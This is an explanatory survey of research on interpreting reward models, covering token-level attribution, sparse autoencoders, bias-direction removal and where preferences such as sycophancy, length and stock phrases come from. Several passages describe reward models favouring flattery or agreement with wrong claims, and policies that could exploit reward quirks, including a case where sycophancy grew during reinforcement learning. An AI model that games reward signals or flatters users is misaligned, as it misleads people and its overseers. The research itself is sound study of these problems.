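Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with a reward only for correct final answers. Also giving every token the reward of its step raised this to 50.6%, and using P2T to divide that reward among the step's tokens raised it to 53.8%. So 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained came from the division among tokens.

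That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the attributions are faithful, meaning that the highlighted tokens determined the reward model's score. Extra weight on numbers and operators might help a policy learn mathematics even if the reward model relied on something else. Training with the same weights shuffled among the tokens of each step would help rule this out, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a run.

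A poor null token can cancel the whole benefit. Accuracy was 53.8% with a padding token, 52.5% with the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, 51.4% with zeros, and 50.3% with the marker that ends a chatbot's turn. The last figure is slightly below the 50.6% without any division among tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end marker signals a completed answer, which the process reward model responds to. They also tried keeping the sign of each influence, which should help if the signs are accurate, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, possibly because the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance.

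Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply gradients to an LLM judge. The judge reads a response and one criterion from a rubric, and answers "True" or "False". The attribution of token t is b_t = g_t · e_t, where g_t is the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's answer with respect to the token's embedding e_t. A softmax turns these numbers into weights, and the weights divide the reward r(x, y):

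r_t = r(x, y) · exp(b_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(b_k/τ).

The parameter τ controls how evenly the credit spreads. All the weights are positive, so a phrase that made the judge less likely to answer "True" still gets a share of the reward for a "True" verdict, though a smaller one.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after ordinary training and 44.5 after training with Grad2Reward. In two training comparisons, Grad2Reward matched ordinary training in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps.

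Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights mattered by using the size of the gradient instead of its product with the embedding. The two versions of this scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench. In their comparison table, the four scores for ordinary training are the same as the untrained model's scores in the main results, which makes both versions look like large improvements over ordinary training. Compared with the ordinary training scores in the main results, both versions did better on two of the four tests and worse on the other two. So the better results with gradient times embedding on three of the four tests suggest that its weights contain useful information, but they don't show that the highly weighted words caused the judge's verdicts.

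A direct test would remove, say, the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions and compare the change in score with the change after removing a random 10%. Neither P2T nor Grad2Reward includes a test like this. Zhang and colleagues give an example about malaria tablets, but it compares the answers of two trained policies and doesn't show which words received credit.

### Explaining one comparison

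*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses attribution to explain a preference. It applies SHAP, a common software package that approximates Shapley values, to responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. In the paper's main example, a user says they feel much better when they get drunk. Annotators preferred the response that suggests deep breaths or mindfulness for stress. In the other response, the assistant begins by saying it is glad the user is enjoying their alcohol intake.

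In the preferred response, "alcohol" had by far the largest SHAP value, +0.7175. "Mindfulness" had +0.2897, "breaths" +0.2038 and "emotions" −0.1485. In the other response, "alcohol" had only +0.1355, "drink" −0.1410 and "enjoying" −0.0329. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to supportive framing rather than isolated keywords.

The large difference between the two values for "alcohol" is consistent with this, but some of the +0.7175 in the preferred response could be a penalty for the broken grammar that results from removing the word. It is the subject of a clause there, and removing it leaves "Sounds like is something you use to calm down". The other response asks how the user feels "when you don't drink alcohol", which still makes sense without the last word. "Using" also has exactly the same value as "mindfulness", and "deep" the same as "breaths", so the software may have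 grouped neighbouring words and split their credit equally.

Oprea and Bâra also used LIME, which scores many versions of a response with words missing and fits a linear formula to the scores. LIME gave "calm" the highest weight in the preferred response, with "alcohol" second. For a second comparison, they report only LIME weights, none larger than 0.0035 in magnitude. Two comparisons are too few to support a claim about the model's general preferences. They tested ten models but don't identify which one these values explain.

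### Scoring every one-token answer

A one-token response has only one part, so its reward doesn't need to be divided. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji as well as whole words.

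The rankings differed even between reward models from the same developer. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked "freedom" first and put "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also ranked some terms for minority groups near the bottom, including "homosexuals" for the Llama model.

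Christian and colleagues repeated the search with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". Rewards for the best thing were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative words in nine of the ten models. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed in five. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions, so the models weren't just ranking words from good to bad.

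More common words also tended to score higher. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the researchers still found a significant effect of word frequency in two models when the prompt asked for the best thing, five when it asked for the greatest and eight when it asked for the worst. A preference for common words could push a policy towards generic writing, but the researchers didn't train a policy to check this.

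Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data contained about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The models' rankings correlated only moderately with the human ranking (an average Kendall's τ of 0.29, where 1 means identical order) and more strongly with each other (0.55). One of the largest disagreements was over "Black people", which ranked about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the models' average ranking. The researchers suggest that training data meant to teach harmlessness may contain such terms mostly in rejected responses. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

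These results don't necessarily carry over to longer answers. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 on its own, but a search over short sequences found that the same word between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text, scored 9.05. A ranking of single tokens can't reveal this effect. Other patterns persisted in the search. Strings of code still scored near the bottom, and longer answers that called the question subjective scored well whether it asked for the best or the worst thing.

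The search covered one model and a few prompts, and Christian and colleagues didn't repeat their tests of word frequency or framing on longer answers. The search also selected for extreme scores, so many of the strings it found are ungrammatical and unlike anything a policy would normally write. One-token answers can show that a reward model treats a word strangely, but not how much that word changes the score of a 300-word answer.

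### Why attribution doesn't predict learning

Even a perfect attribution describes how the reward model produced a score, not how the policy changes in response. Standard training gives every token in a response the same credit, whatever its attribution:

update = A(y) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)).

A(y) is the advantage, which is the response's reward compared with the average for that prompt.

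The size of the change then depends on how predictable each token was. The update to a token's logit, the number from which the policy calculates the token's probability p, is proportional to A(y) · (1 − p). The factor 1 − p is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 0.90 when p = 0.10. If attribution highlights a word that the policy was almost certain to write, that word's logit hardly changes, while the logit of an unlikely and irrelevant word elsewhere in the response changes much more.

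Only many rollouts can separate a feature that affects the reward from a word that happens to appear in the same response. Suppose the half of the responses that contain a list get an advantage of +1, and the other half get −1. If the word "indeed" appears equally often in both halves, its average advantage tends towards zero as the number of responses grows. After 100 responses that contain the word, the average is typically within about 0.1 of zero, and after 10,000, within about 0.01.

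But if "indeed" appears in 60% of the responses with lists and 40% of the others, its average advantage stays at +0.2, however long training continues. An accurate attribution would still assign the word no reward, because the reward model responds only to the list. If the word tends to come before the list, the policy learns to choose it more often because it makes a list more likely. If it comes after the list, it becomes more common because lists do. The covariance that predicts changes in the word's frequency includes both of these effects, which attribution leaves out.

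Methods such as P2T and Grad2Reward change this because they make attributions part of the reward. A habit could become more common because the attribution method gives it too much credit, even if the reward model doesn't score responses higher for having it.

### From a highlighted word to a general preference

A highlighted word may help explain the score of one response. To find out whether it reflects a general preference, a researcher can calculate attributions for a few thousand responses from the current policy and average them for each word that appears in responses to many different prompts. Comparing words at similar positions helps, because some methods assign extra credit to punctuation or the end of a response. Testing 5,000 words at the usual 5% threshold would turn up about 250 by chance, so the researcher should choose candidate words using half of the prompts and check them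 on the other half.

Several highlighted words may express the same attribute. In the answer about drinking, "mindfulness", "breaths" and "calm" all come from the suggestion of a calming exercise. The researcher could collect a few hundred answers to people under stress and replace each calming exercise with an equally long and specific suggestion, such as phoning a friend. If the reward hardly changes, the reward model probably favours practical suggestions in general, and the words about breathing were highlighted only because they expressed one.

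## Looking for preferences inside the reward model

When several highlighted words express the same suggestion, the reward model may represent that suggestion somewhere in its activations. A researcher with access to the network could look for one internal pattern that all the words share, calculate how many points it adds, and remove it to see how the score changes.

Each layer of the network represents each token by a list of numbers called activations. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that can be present to varying degrees.

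### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns thousands of directions from examples, without any labels. Its encoder converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc is a table of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The number z_i is the activation of feature i, and d_i is the direction that the decoder adds when the feature is active. Training minimises

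loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. At λ = 0.1, activating one more feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead, because a count has no useful gradient. Others have no penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

If only 64 of 16,000 features are active at a token, a researcher can read the texts that most strongly activate each one and suggest what that feature represents.

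### From features to points of reward

The scalar head computes the reward as η · φ. If an SAE splits the final activations φ into features, this becomes

r = η · b + Σ_i z_i (d_i · η) + η · ε,

where ε is the part of φ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Feature i therefore contributes z_i (d_i · η) points, its activation times the dot product of its direction with the head's weights. The term η · b is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison.

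Suppose the activations have three numbers instead of thousands, the head's weights are (2, −1, 0), and the SAE reconstructs a response exactly from three features.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with head | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| Apology | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Place names | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

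The contributions add up to −0.4 points. The place-name feature is the most active but adds nothing, because its direction is perpendicular to the head's weights. A response with the same list and place names but no apology would score 1.2 points higher.

This formula doesn't work for features at earlier layers, because the layers above combine them in nonlinear ways. For example, a feature for apologies might lower the reward in an answer about arithmetic but raise it in a reply to a complaint. To measure the effect of such a feature, researchers can ablate it by subtracting z_i d_i from the activations, then run the remaining layers and record the change in reward. This takes a separate run for each feature. They can estimate the effect with less compute as z_i (d_i · ∇r), where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the activations at that layer. The estimate is exact at the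 last layer, where the gradient equals η, but it can be far off at earlier layers, as the gradient estimates for tokens can be.

### "Thank you. No problem!"

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) gave an early demonstration of this approach in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on HH-RLHF. They used gradient estimates on the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest differences in reward to pick out the 300 features that seemed to matter most, then ablated those one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate every feature.

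The features that lowered the reward included ones for "I don't know", repeated text and parts of web addresses. Ablating the "I don't know" feature raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. The features that raised the reward included ones for "No problem!" after a thank-you, and for phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected".

Riggs and Brinkmann then used these features to write responses by hand. On a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the correct answer and a "yo mama" joke. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer raised its reward. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting to being wrong also raised the reward, both on this question and on questions about Mark Twain, whales and planets.

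The features accounted for only part of these effects. Ablating the four thank-you features cancelled the bonus for one wording of the answer but not for another. The researchers couldn't use the features for famous names and films to write high-scoring responses, although those features had looked important. The contribution formula is closest to exact in later layers, but the SAEs for those layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less well.

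One reader of the post asked whether looking at high-scoring responses would have revealed the same preferences. Another counted phrases in the training data and found 940 pairs where only the rejected response contained "https://", and 199 where only the preferred one did, so a text search would have found that preference too. Riggs replied that features also help researchers check their edits. For example, someone who shortens a response may also delete a full stop, and the features can show whether the punctuation affected the reward. Wang and colleagues found searching through SAE features less fruitful than their search with language models.

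Riggs guessed that the reward model behind ChatGPT would not have such silly preferences. Stock phrases may still be a problem for newer models, though. The search by Wang and colleagues identified "Hope this helps!" as a candidate bias in a leading reward model.

### A reward model made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an SAE into the reward model itself. They call the result SARM. They first trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each text sequence. They then discarded all the layers above and connected a new head directly to the features:

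r = Σ_i w_i z_i.

SARM's head and remaining layers were trained on 80,000 preference pairs while the SAE's encoder stayed fixed. Each feature contributes exactly w_i z_i points to the reward, with no reconstruction error, because SARM never rebuilds the original activations.

For each feature, GPT-4o described what the texts that activated it had in common. Features described as calculations and programming or as ethical considerations had positive weights, while those described as derogatory language or harmful advice had negative weights.

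On RewardBench 2, the 4.3-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison had 27 billion parameters and scored 72.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with an untrained layer of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4. Nearly half of that drop came from one of the benchmark's six parts, which tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers. They didn't test an ordinary reward model built from the same lower layers, so it's unclear how much the feature layer raises or lowers accuracy.

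They also tried to change SARM's preferences by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. The rewards of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution for all other responses hardly moved. Part of this result follows from the formula, because multiplying w_i by k adds (k − 1)w_i z_i to each response's reward, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore mainly shows where the feature is active. The "other responses" combined the rejected answers to safety prompts with everything unrelated to safety, so a rise in the rewards of those rejected answers could have been hard to see.

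### Testing features through the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the preference pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about harmful requests, and fitted an SAE to each model's activations. For each feature, they added up its activations over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), then calculated

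s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. GPT-4o rated how closely the top-scoring features related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

They then ranked the preference pairs by how much more strongly the chosen response activated the safe features than the rejected response did, and how much less strongly it activated the unsafe ones. They reversed the labels of the top pairs and trained a new reward model. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, for different ways of choosing which 5% of labels to reverse.

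| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features were much better than the alternatives at finding pairs that affected safety but not chat. Reversing 0.5% of the labels lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. Removing unhelpful pairs had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest raised safety accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after removing 4% at random. Shi and colleagues don't give margins of error for these results.

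This is good evidence that the features contain information about safety. It doesn't prove that the original reward model used them to calculate its scores, because each result comes from a newly trained model. Many of the features respond to refusals, so it would help to know how well a simple search for "I cannot" finds the same pairs.

In one small direct test, Shi and colleagues took a feature for refusing and discouraging harm and multiplied its activation by five. The rewards of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen response's reward rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected response's reward didn't change.

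### Removing a single direction

Researchers who already suspect a bias don't need thousands of features. Fein and colleagues collect the final activations for responses with and without the attribute, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p, then remove that direction from the activations:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

At α = 1, nothing remains along p. The head is linear, so the reward changes by −α(p · h)(η · p).

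They applied this to five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. Their tests used mathematics and general-knowledge questions with known answers.

For length, they compared a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, either in its original form (171 words on average) or in a longer rewrite (477 words). The longer version should win as often as the original. For overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer. For sycophancy, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. In the table, the length and sycophancy columns are percentages, and the hedging columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when they hedged the correct answer.

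| Reward model | Original correct solution wins | Longer one wins: before, after removal | Hedging penalty: before, after removal | Prefers user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7, 46.6 | 9.4, −3.6 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5, 75.9 | 30.6, −1.5 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0, 81.4 | 23.1, 1.8 | 23.7 |
| Allen AI 8B | 81.2 | 56.2, 75.5 | 22.6, 0.5 | 58.3 |
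| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 75.2 | 67.7, 69.8 | 27.1, 0.8 | 30.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it chose long correct solutions 84% of the time, which reflects the familiar preference for length. The four newer models showed the opposite bias and often chose a wrong solution over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that training data designed to prevent a length bias had overcorrected for it. Removing the length direction shrank the gap in all five models, although the improvement for Skywork-V2-8B was not statistically significant.

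The results on hedging are more impressive. Before the correction, Skywork-V2-8B preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one in 99.7% of the questions on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where it ranked the correct answer first, and in 98.6% of those where it didn't. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the reward model now usually favoured hedging only where it ranked a wrong answer first.

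The researchers tested the effect of answer order by moving the correct option to different positions. The newer models tended to do better when the correct option came first, while DeBERTa did better when it came last. Removing the position directions made accuracy vary less with position for some models but not others. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-V2-8B.

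The method did not reliably fix sycophancy. On the general-knowledge test BIG-bench, removing the agreement direction from Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut how often the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, removing the direction from the Allen AI model raised its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction separates agreement from disagreement, but a reward model needs to distinguish agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a false one.

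In the fifth test, Fein and colleagues looked for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. They measured the probability each of ten language models assigned to a response, compared with the median of the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. Most of the correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. But the calculation pools responses to 2,400 prompts, even though rewards aren't directly comparable across prompts, and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply have been better.

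Fein and colleagues class both style and sycophancy as too complex for this method, but they give less evidence for style. They don't report removing a style direction and measuring the rewards again, but they did test how well a linear classifier could detect each attribute before and after removing one direction. For style, the classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random example with the attribute above one without it) fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance level. For length, the AUC started much higher, at 0.84–1.00, but fell to a similar range of 0.51–0.77.

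### What else the correction changes

When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and uncertainty directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. They accept any loss under 5 points, which is a generous threshold because the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

Best-of-N sampling comes closer to how developers use a reward model. With 64 responses per prompt, removing a length direction reduced the average correlation between reward and length within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. An earlier method, which subtracts the overall trend between length and reward, nearly eliminated the correlation across all prompts combined but left it at 0.12 within prompts. On mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the selected responses from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa.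 Accuracy with the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

Removing a direction can also remove information the developer wants to keep. In another test, the responses ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence on the answers it got right. For Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-8B, whose preference for confidence was apparently already useful, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it at 0.35.

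The earlier three-number example shows how such damage can happen. Ablating the apology feature subtracts only that feature's contribution and raises the reward from −0.4 to 0.8. Removing the whole apology direction has the same effect as changing the head's weights from (2, −1, 0) to (2, −0.36, 0.48). Apologies then no longer affect the reward, but the other two features overlap with the apology direction, so their contributions change too. Place names, which previously added nothing, now add 1.92 points, and the total reward becomes 2.86.

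### Labels and confounds

The name of a feature is a guess based on a few examples. One of the three texts printed for SARM's "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly represent polite endings, which would matter a lot to someone investigating stock phrases. A sentence about code reusability also appears under two features, one of which GPT-4o described as calculations and programming and the other as general advice.

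A feature can also track something that merely accompanies the attribute it is named after. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. They trained an SAE on the activations of a Llama language model, not a reward model, as it read the solutions. When they kept only the features that differed between the two groups, the solutions formed two well-separated clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. These features could easily have been mislabeled as good and bad reasoning.

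But 99% of the high-reward solutions put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others. The high-reward solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. One that used the words of the text reached 0.83 in cross-validation. With all the features, the silhouette score was only 0.005. The clean clusters therefore came from choosing features that differed and then measuring how much they differed.

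Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution was complete, which may be too strong. The AUC of 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way, and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed words associated with final answers. Differences in topic or vocabulary could also matter. SAFER also selects features by comparing chosen and rejected responses, so it could likewise select features that reflect any differences in length or format between them.

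### What an intervention can settle

If ablating a feature changes a response's reward, the reward depends on that part of the activations. The change doesn't show whether the feature's name is right, because it would be the same under any name. To test the name, researchers also need to edit the text.

Suppose adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer raises its reward by 2.0 points. If the same addition raises it by only 0.5 points when the thank-you features are ablated in both versions of the answer, then 1.5 points of the effect depend on those features. The researcher should also repeat the test with an unrelated sentence, such as one about the weather. If ablation changes the effect of that sentence just as much, the features probably represent something broader than thanks.

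As with leave-one-out, an ablation that changes nothing may only mean that other features carry the same information. After Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B, a classifier could still distinguish long from short responses with an AUC of 0.77. Amplifying a feature to five times its normal activation may create a value that never occurs with real text, so the response to it may not reflect how the reward model normally works.

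None of these researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a corrected reward model. A policy could exploit a side effect such as the new bonus for place names, and a benchmark with few place names wouldn't reveal that bonus. After removing a direction, developers should use counterfactual pairs to remeasure the reward model's other preferences, including some that weren't a problem before.

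## Where the preferences come from

Removing a direction from a reward model's activations corrects only that model. If the developer trains the next one on the same data, the preference will probably return. A lasting remedy depends on where the preference came from, and there are three main possibilities. The annotators may like the rewarded attribute, the attribute may merely accompany better answers in the preference data, or the reward model may have inherited the preference from the pretrained language model it was built from.

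### What annotators choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to find out which attributes predict people's choices. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The value φ_i is +1 if the first response has more of attribute i, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if there is no difference. They then fitted

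P(first response preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward that is a weighted sum of attributes, so each α_i is measured in reward points. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices on new pairs, and a preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

No single attribute changed the predicted probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to about 0.24 points of reward. If a reward model learned a constant gap of this size, training at β = 5 would raise the attribute's frequency from 20% to about 45%.

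Annotators can also choose an answer that agrees with the user because they don't know it is wrong. For each of 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues paired an answer that corrected and explained it with a persuasive answer that supported it. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were not the users who held these beliefs, so flattery is an unlikely explanation. Some of them probably believed the wrong answer. A developer with this problem needs better-informed annotators.

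The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on the same human data, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive wrong answer above the correction with an explanation 45% of the time. But optimising for its scores had mixed effects. One form of sycophancy, repeating a user's wrong attribution of a poem, became rarer under best-of-N sampling and more common during reinforcement learning.

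A more recent analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), qualifies the evidence that annotators favor flattery. It covers HH-RLHF and two other datasets, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A regression that doesn't control for whether the user was right can't distinguish a preference for flattery from a preference for correct answers that happen to agree with the user.

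### Letting the data suggest the attributes

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their 23 attributes in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find them. The input to this SAE comes from the preference pairs and not from a reward model's activations:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's.
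2. An SAE with 32 features learns to rebuild these differences, using about four features per pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ. A smaller model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't correlate with its activations.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

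The first three steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, without using the annotators' choices. In PRISM, for example, the responses come from 21 different language models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to express diverse values in four answers to each prompt, so the responses differ more in content. If the responses being compared never differ in an attribute, annotators can't express a preference about it, and any effect it later has on the reward model's scores must come from somewhere else.

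Movva and colleagues studied seven public datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found and the percentage-point change in win rate for responses with each feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
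| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

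On average, these features recovered about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. Some annotators in Community Alignment also wrote their reasons. In 60.4% of cases, the stated reason matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Preferences often conflict between datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while visitors to Chatbot Arena voted heavily against refusals. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so the reward model may learn a compromise that suits none of the groups, or learn to apply one group's taste to prompts that resemble that group's prompts.

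People within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, the largest penalty in the dataset. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. This preference also varied the most among annotators, which suggests that much of it is a matter of taste.

To test a repair, they took the Chatbot Arena pairs in which one response refused and the other complied, often with unsafe content. They swapped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was most active and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on the other parts stayed within the original model's margin of error. They didn't train a policy against the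 repaired model.

### When the attribute only accompanies better answers

Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability and found that the prompts had nothing to do with the subject, so answers that emphasised it were off-topic. This is a simpler explanation than a dislike of environmentalism among the annotators, 75% of whom described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject itself and mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to reduce their carbon footprint.

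This kind of mistake is likely when the surface attribute is easier to detect than the quality that annotators care about. A reward model that judges relevance badly can improve its predictions by using sustainability as a clue, which would be unnecessary if it could judge relevance perfectly.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for such attributes by comparing two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both have the same architecture, with 435 million parameters, and learned from the same three earlier datasets, but only one of them also learned from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 attributes. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets that the data should teach. The other 17, which the researchers call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

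r(x, y) = c(x) + β₁f₁(y) + … + β₁₉f₁₉(y) + error,

where f_i is 1 if the response has attribute i and 0 otherwise, and c(x) is a constant for each pair. (These β's are regression coefficients and have nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) Each coefficient, which they call a feature imprint, estimates how many points the attribute adds when the others stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 points in the model trained without HH-RLHF and +2.09 in the model trained with it, so that preference came from the HH-RLHF data. The imprint of eloquence was already 1.40 points in the model without HH-RLHF and only 0.81 in the model with it, so HH-RLHF can't have been the original source of that preference.

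Revel and colleagues' second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It fell from 43% to 26% after training on HH-RLHF. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the annotators before training and disagreed afterwards. Revel and colleagues treat the 26% as a systematic failure, but it amounts to an accuracy of 74%, slightly higher than the accuracy Sharma and colleagues cite for a much larger preference model on the helpfulness part of the data. The labels themselves may therefore be hard to predict.

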